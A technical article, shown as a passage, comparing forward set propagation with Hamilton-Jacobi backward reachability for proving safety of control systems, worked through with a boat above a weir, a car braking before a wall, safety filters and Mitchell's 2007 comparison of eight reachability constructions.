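# Hamilton-Jacobi backward reachability as an alternative to forward set propagation

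## Two ways to prove that a system stays out of danger

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, determines which states a changing system can reach. Engineers use it to prove safety properties, such as that two aircraft keep their distance or that an insulin pump never lets a patient's blood sugar climb too high. Forward set propagation computes every state the system might reach from its possible starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi backward reachability works back from the failure states to find every state from which no control can guarantee that the system avoids failure. The solution to a partial differential equation describes this set, and the method is named after William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi, who studied equations of this kind in the nineteenth century.

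### What there is to prove

The state $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that describe it now, such as position and speed for a car or about a dozen numbers for a quadrotor. The operator chooses the control $u$ within the limits of the motors or brakes. The disturbance $d$ is an input the operator does not choose, such as wind, sensor error or another pilot's turns, and the operator knows only bounds on it. The state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$. The unsafe set contains the states that count as failure, and a function $l(x)$ is zero or negative exactly on this set. The horizon $T$ is the length of time the safety claim is meant to cover.

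The first example is a boat on a river above a weir. Its state is its distance $x$ from the weir in metres. The motor pushes the boat upstream at a speed $u$ of at most 3 metres per second, and the current carries it downstream at a speed $d$ between 0 and 2 metres per second, so $\dot{x} = u - d$. The unsafe set is $x \le 0$, and $l(x)$ can be $x$.

One simulated run that ends in the unsafe set proves that a system is unsafe, but even a thousand safe runs can't prove that it is safe, because each run covers only one starting state and one course of the disturbance out of infinitely many. Random simulation can easily miss rare failures. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulate a small system with three continuous variables and four modes of behaviour from 5,000 random starts, and only 6 of the runs enter one of the modes. They also mention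 more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, therefore reserves the term "reachability algorithm" for methods that cover every trajectory from a given set at once.

### Pushing a set forward

Forward propagation usually starts with a system that has a fixed controller mapping states to controls, so only the starting state and the disturbance are unknown. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in at time $t$, from any permitted starting state under any permitted disturbance. If none of these sets intersects the unsafe set between time 0 and the horizon, the system is safe over that horizon.

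Suppose the boat starts between 10 and 12 metres from the weir and its motor runs at a steady 1 metre per second. Depending on the current, the boat moves at anything from 1 metre per second upstream to 1 metre per second downstream. After $t$ seconds it is between $10 - t$ and $12 + t$ metres from the weir. This range is 1 to 21 metres at 9 seconds and reaches the weir at 10 seconds. The steady motor is therefore safe only for horizons shorter than 10 seconds.

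Here the set comes out exactly, which is rare. For many types of system, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, point out, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Practical methods compute an enclosure instead, a set of simple shape that contains the true one. For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax + d$, with the controller folded into the matrix $A$ and $d$ confined to a set $D$, the procedure cuts the horizon into short steps of length $\tau$ and draws a shape $S_0$ around every state the system can occupy during the first step. Each later shape follows from the one before:

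$$S_k = e^{A\tau} S_{k-1} \oplus \tau D \oplus \beta B$$

The matrix $e^{A\tau}$ moves every point of the shape to where the system would carry it in one step without any disturbance. The sign $\oplus$ means adding every point of one set to every point of another, so $\tau D$ widens the shape to allow for the disturbance during one step. The last term is a small ball that covers the error from working in steps, and its radius shrinks like $\tau^2$. The last task is to check whether any $S_k$ meets the unsafe set.

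Zonotopes are a popular shape for this work. A zonotope is a centre point plus a list of vectors, called generators, each of which may be added in any proportion between −1 and 1. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram, and more generators give a polygon with more sides. Zonotopes suit the recurrence because a program can move one by moving its generators and add two by joining their lists. But the list gets longer at every step, so the work over $N$ steps grows with $N^2$. The list grows much faster when the model comes from measurements and is uncertain. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026), one step that combines a set of models having 10 generators with a zonotope having 20 produces a zonotope with 230. To limit this growth, programs repeatedly replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it.

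### Why the enclosures loosen

Repeatedly replacing a set with a simpler enclosure can greatly overestimate it. Suppose a system has no disturbance and only rotates every state about the origin, and we enclose its states in upright squares. If each step rotates the square by 45 degrees, the upright square drawn around the result has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps make the growth worse. At one degree per step, a full turn multiplies the width by about 480. This is called the wrapping effect. Althoff and his co-authors explain more generally that the recurrence's error shrinks in proportion to $\tau$ if the sets are never simplified, but that reducing $\tau$ generally stops helping if they are simplified at every step. Research on the problem continues. *RAZeR* (2026), which is about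 choosing between ways to simplify zonotopes, measures how much accuracy each simplification loses both immediately and over time.

For linear systems, the program can keep the effect of the starting states separate from the effect of the disturbance. It moves each part forward at its original complexity and adds the disturbance parts to a running total that no later step has to move. Because the shapes it moves never grow more complicated, the program doesn't need to re-enclose them, and time and memory grow only linearly with the number of steps.

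The computed set also grows for two other reasons. First, disturbances add up. Some of that growth is real, as with the boat, whose stretch of river widened by 2 metres every second without any approximation. But approximation error accumulates too. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) splits the reachable set into a part that comes from the starting states, whose error at any step does not depend on earlier steps, and a part that comes from the inputs, whose error accumulates as that part does. Second, nonlinear systems add linearisation error. The usual method replaces the dynamics near the current set with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the approximation's error. That bound grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so a set twice as wide can have four times the error, which makes the next set wider and its error larger.

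How much this matters varies widely between problems. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), one test system needed at most 10 starting boxes and under 0.31 seconds for horizons up to 2, but 56 boxes and about 20 seconds at a horizon of 4, while another hardly changed. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov's *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005) reports that for some problems the error bounds become overly pessimistic or the computation breaks down. Neural-network controllers add another source of error. A common approach passes sets back and forth between a tool for the network and a tool for the physics, and each pass requires a conversion between shapes that discards how the variables depend on one another. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) describes the results as correct but often too conservative to be useful. Splitting the starting set into pieces and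 taking the union of the results helps, sometimes drastically, according to *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023). However, the number of pieces can become large, since halving every side of a ten-dimensional box gives 1,024 of them.

Contracting systems are the exception, because their neighbouring trajectories draw together. For example, a pendulum swinging in oil comes to rest in the same place after any gentle push. The dynamics shrink the enclosure, including its error, so bounds can stay tight over long horizons.

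### Working backwards from the unsafe set

The backward question drops the fixed controller and the fixed starting states. It concerns every state at once: from here, can the disturbance force the system into the unsafe set within the horizon, whatever the control does? The states for which the answer is yes form the backward reachable tube. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, define it in a form that, in the notation used here, reads

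$$\{\,x : \exists \gamma \;\; \forall u(\cdot) \;\; \exists s \in [0,T], \;\; l(\xi(s)) \le 0\,\}$$

Here $\xi(s)$ is the state at time $s$ of a system that started at $x$, with control $u$ and the disturbance that the strategy $\gamma$ produces in response to $u$. The state $x$ is in the tube if there exists a strategy for the disturbance such that, for all controls, there exists a moment within the horizon at which the system is in the unsafe set. The last "there exists" makes this a tube. A backward reachable set, in the narrow sense, includes only states that end up in the unsafe set at exactly time $T$, so it could leave out a state from which a boat goes over the weir halfway through the horizon.

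The order of the first two phrases determines how strong the opponent is. The strategy $\gamma$ comes first, but it is a rule for responding to the control, so it may use everything the control has done up to the present instant and nothing the control will do later. If the definition required a fixed schedule of gusts instead, the disturbance would have to commit to it in advance for the whole horizon. A pilot can dodge an intruder far more easily when its flight path is known in advance than when it can react, so the resulting tube could only be smaller, and it would be too optimistic. Real wind does not respond to the rudder, but Bansal and colleagues justify giving the disturbance this advantage by noting that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for whatever control the operator chose.

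The boat's motor can make 3 metres per second and the current at most 2, so the boat can hold its place anywhere above the weir. The tube is therefore the unsafe set itself, $x \le 0$, for every horizon. If the motor's top speed were 1.5 metres per second, the strongest current would carry the boat downstream at 0.5 metres per second even at full power. The tube would then be $x \le 0.5\,T$, which extends 10 metres above the weir for a horizon of 20 seconds and 1,800 metres for an hour.

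A tube can only grow as the horizon lengthens, since a disturbance that can force a failure within 10 seconds can also force one within 20. If the tube stops growing, it has converged, and the states outside it form the safe set, from which some control keeps the system out of danger forever. The boat with the strong motor has a safe set, but the boat with the weak motor doesn't, however long the river is. In general, the tube is computed from a value function $V$, the closest approach to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance, which is zero or negative exactly inside the tube. Solving for $V$ also gives the control that keeps the system out of the tube.

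Forward propagation can sometimes cover an unlimited horizon as well. If everything the system can reach in the next time step already lies inside the sets computed so far, the system can never leave those sets and the calculation can stop. An enclosure that grows at every step rarely meets this condition, and most set-propagation methods cover only a finite horizon. A finite horizon can be enough. Chen and Sankaranarayanan observe that many failures occur early if they occur at all, and that drifting parameters may make a model useless beyond a certain time anyway.

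Set propagation scales to larger systems than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does. The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation stores values on a grid over the state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas the computation in many set-propagation methods grows only polynomially. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses set propagation for this reason. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say set propagation can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables and nonlinear ones with tens.

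### Which errors are safe

Both methods nearly always produce approximations, and the direction of the error matters for safety. An over-approximation is a computed set that contains the true one. Over-approximating a forward reachable set is cautious, because if the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, no trajectory can enter the unsafe set. A forward set that is too small may leave out a trajectory that does enter it.

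The same holds for the backward tube, though for a different reason, because everything outside the tube counts as safe. For the boat with the weak motor and a horizon of 20 seconds, the true tube is $x \le 10$. If a program computes $x \le 12$, the operator gives up two metres of safe river. The states in those two metres are called false unsafe, because they are safe but declared unsafe. If the program computes $x \le 8$, the operator may let the boat drift to 9 metres, from where the strongest current takes it over the weir in 18 seconds. That state is called false safe, because it is unsafe but declared safe. The safe set is the complement of the converged tube, so the cautious error there is a set that is too small.

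A method is sound if every state it declares safe is safe in the model. A sound method may still declare any number of safe states unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole state space is a sound but useless enclosure of any reachable set. Many sound methods keep their guarantee by discarding information only in ways that err towards declaring states unsafe. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*, for instance, treats dependent coefficients as if they varied independently, which enlarges the set and keeps every reachable state inside it. The guarantee applies only to the model, so a proof that assumes a current of at most 2 metres per second doesn't establish safety in a river where the current can reach 2.5.

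When a sound method fails to prove that a system is safe, the system may still be safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan used Flow*, a set propagation program, to analyse two versions of an automated insulin controller for patients with type 1 diabetes. For one version, the computed sets stay below a blood glucose of 260 milligrams per decilitre over 24 hours, which proves that the modelled patient's glucose does too. For the other, the sets exceed that limit. The patient's glucose might really exceed it, or the enclosure might be too loose, and the method cannot supply an example trajectory to show which.

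Backward computation on a grid has a different weakness. Even an accurate solution can place the edge of the tube slightly inside the true edge, so that the states between the two are wrongly classified as safe. In his lecture slides, *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, Mitchell (2007) says that the forward, shape-based methods guarantee an over-approximation. He claims high accuracy for his own grid method instead, and the only backward method in his comparison that guarantees an over-approximation is a different one, based on viability kernels.

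## A car braking before a wall: the safe set worked out by hand

A car driving straight at a wall has a state of only two numbers, few enough to find the value function with pencil and paper. Let $p$ be the distance from the front bumper to the wall in metres, and $v$ the speed towards the wall in metres per second, which is negative when the car reverses. The control $u$ is the acceleration that the pedals produce, from −5 m/s² under full braking to 5 m/s² under full throttle. The disturbance $d$ lies between −1 and 1 m/s² and covers slopes, wind and worn tyres. The state changes at the rates

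$$\dot p = -v, \qquad \dot v = u + d$$

The unsafe set is $p \le 0$, so $l(x) = p$, and a car that just touches the wall has failed.

### The worst closest approach

The value function at state $x$ and time $t$, with the horizon ending at time $T$, is

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma}\,\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\min_{s\in[t,T]} l(\xi(s))$$

The minimum on the right is the closest that one trajectory $\xi$ comes to failure. The supremum is the best value any control can achieve, and the infimum takes the disturbance strategy $\gamma$ that is worst for the control. The formula replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the car crashes with a distance whose sign gives the answer. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses nearly the same formula.

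For the car, both optimal choices are easy to see. Any extra speed at any moment brings the car nearer to the wall, so the best control is full braking from the start and the worst disturbance is a constant push of 1 m/s² towards the wall. Together they slow the car by 4 m/s². After $s$ seconds it is $p - vs + 2s^2$ metres from the wall, and it stops after $v/4$ seconds, having covered $v^2/8$ metres. Write $\tau = T - t$ for the time left. For a car moving towards the wall,

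$$V = \begin{cases} p - v\tau + 2\tau^2 & \text{if } \tau < v/4 \\ p - v^2/8 & \text{if } \tau \ge v/4 \end{cases}$$

The first line applies when the horizon ends while the car is still braking, and the second when the car has time to stop. For a car that is standing still or reversing, $V = p$, because it never has to get closer to the wall than it is now.

### From the closest approach to an equation

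Few systems have an optimal control that one can guess, so the method needs an equation for $V$ that doesn't require one. The derivation looks a short time $\delta$ ahead. The closest approach over the whole remaining horizon is either the distance now or the closest approach from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. The best that the control can guarantee from the next state onwards is, by definition, the value there. So, for small $\delta$,

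$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,d),\, t+\delta\big) \Big\}$$

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same recursion for systems that move in discrete steps without a disturbance. The recursion is related to Bellman's equation, the basic recursion of dynamic programming.

Over such a short step, $V$ changes by about $\delta\,(D_tV + \nabla V \cdot f)$. Here $D_tV$ is the rate at which the value changes with the clock while the state stays fixed, and $\nabla V$ is the list of its slopes in each state variable. Only $\nabla V \cdot f$ depends on the inputs. With the best control and the worst disturbance it becomes the Hamiltonian:

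$$H = \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides of the recursion leaves $0 = \min\{\,l - V,\; \delta\,(D_tV + H)\}$. The smaller of two numbers is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero, and dividing the second number by $\delta$ doesn't affect that. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\{\,D_tV + H,\;\; l - V\,\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

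The end condition holds because, with no time left, the closest approach is the present distance. The inequality is named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of pursuit games in the 1950s, because it includes a disturbance. Without one, it is usually called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality. Wang and colleagues measure $t$ as the length of the horizon instead of the time on the clock, so their time derivative has a minus sign.

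Each term of the minimum covers one case. Where $l - V = 0$, the system is now at its closest approach to the unsafe set. Where $D_tV + H = 0$, the closest approach is still ahead, and $V$ stays constant along the trajectory if both sides act optimally. Because $V$ can never exceed $l$, a trajectory that enters the unsafe set and leaves it again still counts as a failure. Without the $l - V$ term, the equation would describe only where the system is at the end of the horizon.

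For the car, write $V_p$ and $V_v$ for the two slopes. Then $\nabla V \cdot f = -vV_p + V_v(u + d)$. The control can add up to $5|V_v|$ and the disturbance can take away up to $|V_v|$, so

$$H = -vV_p + 4|V_v|$$

It doesn't matter here which side chooses first, because the two inputs add. For $V = p - v^2/8$, the slopes are $1$ and $-v/4$, so the Hamiltonian is $-v + 4 \cdot v/4 = 0$. Since $l - V = v^2/8$ is never negative, the minimum is zero as required. For a reversing car, $V = p$ gives $l - V = 0$ and $H = -v$, which is positive because $v$ is negative, so the minimum is again zero. The formula for short horizons also works, because $D_tV = v - 4\tau$ and $H = -v + 4\tau$ sum to zero.

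The formula $p - v^2/8$ doesn't contain the time, so $D_tV = 0$ and the equation reduces to its stationary form:

$$\min\{\,H,\;\; l - V\,\} = 0$$

The stationary equation has no end condition, so it can have more than one solution. Suppose we cut $l$ off at −10 metres, so that no crash counts as worse than that. The constant function $V = -10$ then solves the equation, since its slopes are all zero and it never exceeds $l$, but it marks every state as unsafe. Bansal and Tomlin mention the same problem with constant functions and use the end condition to rule them out.

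A smooth but wrong solution $W$ can err only on the cautious side, by underestimating the true closest approach. If $H \ge 0$ everywhere, some control can keep $W$ from falling whatever the disturbance does. If $W \le l$ as well, then $l$ never drops below the starting value of $W$, so $W$ is at most the true closest approach. Because $p - v^2/8$ satisfies the stationary equation, the car can always keep at least that many metres from the wall, and under the constant push of 1 m/s² it can do no better.

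The car's value function is smooth, which is unusual. If a car could steer around a post, $V$ would have a crease, and no gradient, at the states where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. The value function is then a viscosity solution, which is defined by comparing $V$ at each crease with smooth functions that touch it from above or below. According to Wang and colleagues, if $l$ is bounded and has limited slope, the finite-horizon value function has a gradient almost everywhere.

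### When the tube stops growing

For each speed, the backward reachable tube ($V \le 0$) is a range of distances from the wall, and the table gives the upper end of that range in metres.

| Speed | 2 s horizon | 5 s horizon | 7.5 s horizon | Any longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 m/s | 32 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 m/s | 52 | 100 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

A car 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is outside the 2-second tube, and it can avoid the wall for 2 seconds. But after 2 seconds of full braking against the worst disturbance, it is 8 metres from the wall, still moving at 12 m/s, and needs 18 metres to stop. It hits the wall about 2.8 seconds after it starts braking, at about 9 m/s. Treating the 2-second tube as the boundary of safe driving therefore makes 40 metres a false safe state, even though the computation contains no error. The true boundary at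 20 m/s is 50 metres.

For speeds up to 30 m/s the tube stops growing at 7.5 seconds, the longest time any of these cars needs to stop. The recursion computes the value for a slightly longer horizon from only $l$, the dynamics and the value for the present horizon. If one step leaves $V$ unchanged everywhere, every later step must too, because it starts from the same function. The 7.5-second result therefore holds for all longer horizons, and the table's last column doesn't require computing each of them. This argument requires that the dynamics, the input limits and the unsafe set don't change with time. It would fail for a wall that moved on a schedule, unless the wall's position became part of the state.

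Without a speed limit, a horizon of $T$ seconds gives the tube's final boundary only for speeds up to $4T$. The boundary at any given speed eventually stops moving, but the tube keeps growing at higher speeds however long the computation runs. In practice, programs work on a bounded region of states and stop when the values no longer change. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, reports that the unsafe set typically stops growing after some time. For a small robot steering around obstacles at 0.3 m/s, this took a horizon of one second.

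### The same car under forward propagation

Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Forward propagation requires an assumption about the driver's control. If we allow any control, the fastest trajectory combines full throttle with the worst disturbance, an acceleration of 6 m/s². It covers $20s + 3s^2$ metres in $s$ seconds and reaches the wall after about 2.2 seconds. The forward reachable set therefore meets the unsafe set, and the proof fails. The set is exact, so the failure doesn't come from loose enclosures. It correctly shows that a reckless driver could crash, but $V = 60 - 50 = 10$ shows that a careful driver can stay at least 10 metres from the wall.

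With a fixed policy, forward propagation does much better. If the car brakes fully until it stops and then holds still, it decelerates at between 4 and 6 m/s², depending on the disturbance, so it stops after 3.3 to 5 seconds, between 10 and 26.7 metres from the wall. None of these positions is unsafe, and the car doesn't move after 5 seconds, so this proof covers every horizon too. The proof applies only to that policy and that starting state. A car starting at 61 metres or 21 m/s needs a new calculation, or one that begins from a set of starting states that includes it.

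A failed forward proof also doesn't show whether a different policy would have avoided the collision. If the car brakes at only 3 m/s², the worst disturbance reduces this to 2 m/s², and the car needs 100 metres to stop. Forward propagation from 60 metres then finds a collision, although full braking would stop the car in time. From 45 metres it finds a collision even under full braking, and no policy would have helped. Only the backward calculation separates these two cases, because it optimizes over all policies.

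### Brakes that cannot beat the disturbance

If the disturbance can be as strong as the brakes, up to 5 m/s², the worst disturbance exactly cancels full braking and the car keeps its speed. The Hamiltonian is $-vV_p$, the value is $V = p - v\tau$ and the tube over a horizon $T$ is $p \le vT$. Like the tube of the boat with the weak motor, it grows without limit as the horizon increases. At 20 m/s, it extends to 72 kilometres for a one-hour horizon. Any car moving towards the wall, however slowly, is therefore safe only for a limited time.

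With $l$ again cut off at −10 metres, the value of every approaching car falls to −10 as the horizon grows. This includes a car 100 metres away moving at a centimetre per second, which takes 10,000 seconds to arrive. A car standing still at 100 metres keeps its value of 100. The value varies continuously with speed for every finite horizon, but in the limit it jumps from 100 at zero speed to −10 at any speed towards the wall. Wang and colleagues warn that, in general, the infinite-horizon value function need not be continuous. A program that approximates it with smooth curves or a coarse grid can be inaccurate near such a jump.

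*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists two defects of the infinite-horizon formulation: the value function can jump, and the stationary equation has extra solutions. A common repair is to discount the future by multiplying the distance at time $s$ by $e^{-\lambda s}$ for some small positive $\lambda$. Passing the wall still gives a negative value, but a late breach gives a small one, so the creeping car's value ends up near zero instead of −10. The paper lists the discounted value as continuous and as the only solution of its equation. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) shows that, for a wider class of tasks that combine avoiding failure with reaching a goal, the discounted update rule is a contraction. This means that each update brings any two candidate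 functions closer together by a fixed factor, so repeated updates converge from any starting guess.

If a trajectory stays safe for ever, its discounted distances shrink towards zero, so the smallest of them is effectively zero. In the formulation that Choi and colleagues list, every safe state therefore has the value zero, whether the car has one metre to spare or fifty, and the function no longer measures the margin.

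### What the converged set is

As the horizon lengthens, the tube cannot shrink and the value at each state cannot rise. If $l$ is bounded below, the value therefore converges and the tube grows towards a final set. Whether it gets there in finite time, and whether anything useful is left outside it, depends on how well the control can counter the disturbance at the tube's edge. For a set with a smooth boundary, Choi and colleagues require every boundary state to have a control that stops the state from moving outward, whatever the disturbance. The tube stops growing once its whole edge satisfies this condition.

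For the car, we can check the condition directly. Under full braking, $V = p - v^2/8$ changes at the rate $\frac{v}{4}(1 - d)$, which is zero for the worst disturbance, $d = 1$, and positive for any other. If the disturbance could be as strong as the brakes, the rate could fall to $-v$ and the car could cross the edge of the safe set. For a complicated system, we usually have to solve the equation to find out whether the tube converges within the region of interest.

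The set outside the converged tube is robustly controlled invariant, which means that from every state in it, the control can keep the system in the set for ever, whatever the disturbance does. If the disturbance could force the car from a safe state into the tube, it could then force a crash, so that state would already be in the tube. The set is also the largest robustly controlled invariant set that excludes the wall, because from any state in such a set the control can avoid the wall for ever, so the state can't be in the tube. Choi and colleagues define invariance with a small allowance, because at the exact edge of a set the disturbance can react to the control and push the state out by an arbitrarily small distance.

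This is a stronger result than most safety proofs give, because the converged tube contains no safe states wrongly marked as unsafe, apart from numerical error. No correct rule for this model can therefore allow more states. The rule "keep at least $v^2/4$ metres from the wall", for example, can be proved safe, but at 20 m/s it classifies every state between 50 and 100 metres as unsafe when all of them are safe.

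### A filter for any driver

The safe control attains the maximum in $H$, pushing the state in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. With a finite horizon it also depends on the time left, but once $V$ has converged it depends only on the current state. For a car approaching the wall, it is always full braking.

A safety filter combines this control with any other controller, which could be a human driver or an untested neural network:

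$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{driver}} & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ u_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At a steady 20 m/s, the filter does nothing until the car is 50 metres from the wall, then brakes fully. Engineers call this version least restrictive because it overrides the driver only when necessary for safety. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used it to let a quadrotor learn to fly close to the ground by trial and error. The filter did not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, and the quadrotor never crashed while learning.

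The formula works as written only if the filter can act continuously and touching the wall does no harm. With the worst disturbance throughout, a car that starts braking at $V = 0$ stops with its bumper against the wall. The remedy is to intervene at a small positive value of $V$. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) points out that the converged value function defines a safe invariant set for each level. A filter that acts at $V = 2$ therefore keeps the car at least 2 metres from the wall.

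Real filters also check the state only at intervals. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second and the car is just over 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with the driver on full throttle and the worst disturbance pushing. By the next check the car is 48 metres away, moving at 20.6 m/s, and needs 53 metres to stop. If the disturbance persists, the car hits the wall at over 6 m/s despite full braking. To correct for this, Borquez computes a second, slightly larger tube containing every state from which the worst control and the worst disturbance could reach the original tube within one interval. At 20 m/s, this moves the trigger from 50 metres to about 55.

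Borquez tested this in simulation with the small steering robot, which had to cross an enclosure containing four round obstacles under a controller that ignored them. With the original tube as the trigger, between 5 and 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions, depending on the interval between checks. With the expanded tube, between 67 and 86 were. The paper proves that the expanded tube guarantees safety, but the proof assumes that the safe control, once it takes over, can change continuously. A robot steering around an obstacle needs this assumption, unlike a braking car, whose safe control is constant, and Borquez accepts that the method gives no guarantee in practice. The remaining collisions were shallow, with a median depth of 6 to 16 millimetres. That is less than the 20-millimetre spacing of the grid on which Borquez computed the tube, so numerical error may account for some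 of them.

The least restrictive filter can also be unpleasant to ride in. At the edge of the tube, if there happens to be no disturbance, full braking from 20 m/s raises $V$ by 5 metres per second, so $V$ becomes positive at once and the filter hands control back. A driver who is still pressing the throttle takes the car straight back to the edge, and the car lurches between full braking and full throttle. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give a smoother version that limits how fast the value may fall, requiring $\dot V \ge -kV$ under the worst disturbance for a chosen constant $k$. For the car this works out as

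$$u \le -5 + \frac{4kV}{v}$$

With $k = 0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the driver may still accelerate at 1 m/s² when the car is 110 metres from the wall. At 80 metres the filter requires braking at 2 m/s², and at 50 metres it requires full braking. The right-hand side never falls below −5 while the car is outside the tube, so the brakes are always strong enough. Borquez and colleagues prove the general result for any $k \ge 0$ wherever $V$ has a gradient. The ride is smoother, but the driver has to slow down earlier. A larger $k$ delays the intervention.

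As with the boat's current, the guarantee holds only while the disturbance stays within its assumed bound. If it reaches 2 m/s² on an unexpectedly steep road, a car at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop, so it will crash if the filter first brakes at 50 metres. Assuming a bound of 3 m/s² would cover this case but double the required distance to 100 metres on every road. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty for any safety analysis that depends on a model. In their experiment, they switched on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered, which could drive it into the ground even under the safe control. They then had the vehicle compare its measured motion with the model's predictions during flight and apply the safe control early once the two disagreed. With this check, the quadrotor backed away from the fan.

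## A circuit where forward propagation wins: Mitchell's comparison of 2007

Forward propagation failed for the braking car when the calculation allowed every control, because a reckless driver can hit the wall. In his 2007 paper, Mitchell worked out in general which reachability calculations can answer which safety questions, and how numerical errors grow in each calculation. He found that the backward tube answers more questions than any other construction, but that for many ordinary systems a backward calculation magnifies errors that a forward one would shrink.

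### Eight constructions

Mitchell's eight constructions come from three two-way choices. The calculation can run forward from the starting states or backward from the unsafe set. It can produce a set, which covers one exact time, or a tube, which covers all times up to the horizon. His basic model has a single input, which can be chosen to cause failure or to prevent it.

A worst-case input acts like a disturbance, so a state counts as soon as some input produces the failure. A best-case input acts like a control, so a state counts only if every input produces the failure. In the notation used so far, the two backward tubes are

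$$\text{worst case: } \{x : \exists u(\cdot)\;\; \exists s\in[0,T],\;\; l(\xi(s)) \le 0\}$$

$$\text{best case: } \{x : \forall u(\cdot)\;\; \exists s\in[0,T],\;\; l(\xi(s)) \le 0\}$$

Mitchell assumes that a starting state and an input signal always determine exactly one trajectory. He calls this assumption idealised and gives most weight to his negative results, because a construction that fails even in that setting isn't worth implementing.

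### Safety against every input

A point in the plane drifts right at unit speed, while the input moves it up or down at no more than unit speed. It starts in the square from 0 to 2 in both directions. The unsafe rectangle runs from 2 to 4 horizontally and from 7 to 8 vertically. The most dangerous start is the top left corner, at height 2, because it is the highest start with the most time to climb. If the point climbs at full speed from there, it is at height 6 when it passes the rectangle's right edge, so the system is safe for every input. If the starting region extends up to height 4 instead, a full-speed climb from the new top left corner reaches the rectangle after 3 time units.

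Mitchell computes all four worst-case constructions for examples like these. Their verdicts agree, and he proves that they always will. A failure is a single trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe state, so a search from either end can find it. The worst-case definitions use only existential quantifiers, whose order doesn't matter, so the tube is the union of the sets at each instant. An engineer checking whether a system is safe under all inputs can therefore use whichever construction is easiest to compute, provided that a calculation with sets rather than tubes covers every instant up to the horizon.

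### Safety under some input

The agreement no longer holds with a best-case input, one chosen to avoid the unsafe region. Mitchell uses the same drifting point. The starting block runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and the unsafe block from 5 to 7, and both are centred on the horizontal axis. The best control steers the point up if it starts in the upper half and down if it starts in the lower half.

If the unsafe block extends 2 units above and below the axis, a point on the axis needs 2 time units to clear it. The backward tube is therefore the unsafe block plus a triangle whose tip lies 2 units to the block's left, at 3. The starting block ends at 2, so every start is safe. If the unsafe block extends 4 units each way, the tip lies at 1, inside the starting block, and some starts cannot avoid the unsafe block.

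The forward best-case tube contains the states that some starting state reaches whatever the input does. It also consists of a block and a triangle, but the triangle now points to the right from the starting block, and its length depends on that block's height. The starting block's height has nothing to do with whether the point can dodge the unsafe block, and the verdicts show it:

| Start extends above and below the axis by | Unsafe block extends by | Can the control always avoid it? | Backward tube meets the start? | Forward tube meets the unsafe block? |
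|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | no | yes | yes |

An overlap should mean danger. The backward tube is right in every row, and the forward tube is wrong in the two middle rows.

The order of choices in the definition explains both errors. The forward version fixes the unsafe state, then the input, and only then the starting state. If the forward tube misses the unsafe block, then for each unsafe state there is an input that keeps every trajectory away from it, but that input may drive the system into a different unsafe state. If the two overlap, then every input brings some starting state to failure, but it may be a different starting state each time, and each of them might have escaped under a different input. Mitchell proves that the forward best-case constructions give no information about whether a safe input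 exists. A safe input exists for every starting state if and only if the backward best-case tube doesn't overlap the starting states.

### Why one instant is not enough

Even a backward reachable set can miss an inevitable failure if it covers only one instant. Mitchell's example is $\dot{x} = b - 2$, where the input $b$ lies between −1 and 1. We can picture this as a boat in a steady current of 2 metres per second with a motor that manages only 1. This time the unsafe set is just the metre of water below the weir, from −1 to 0, so a boat that passes through it leaves the unsafe set again.

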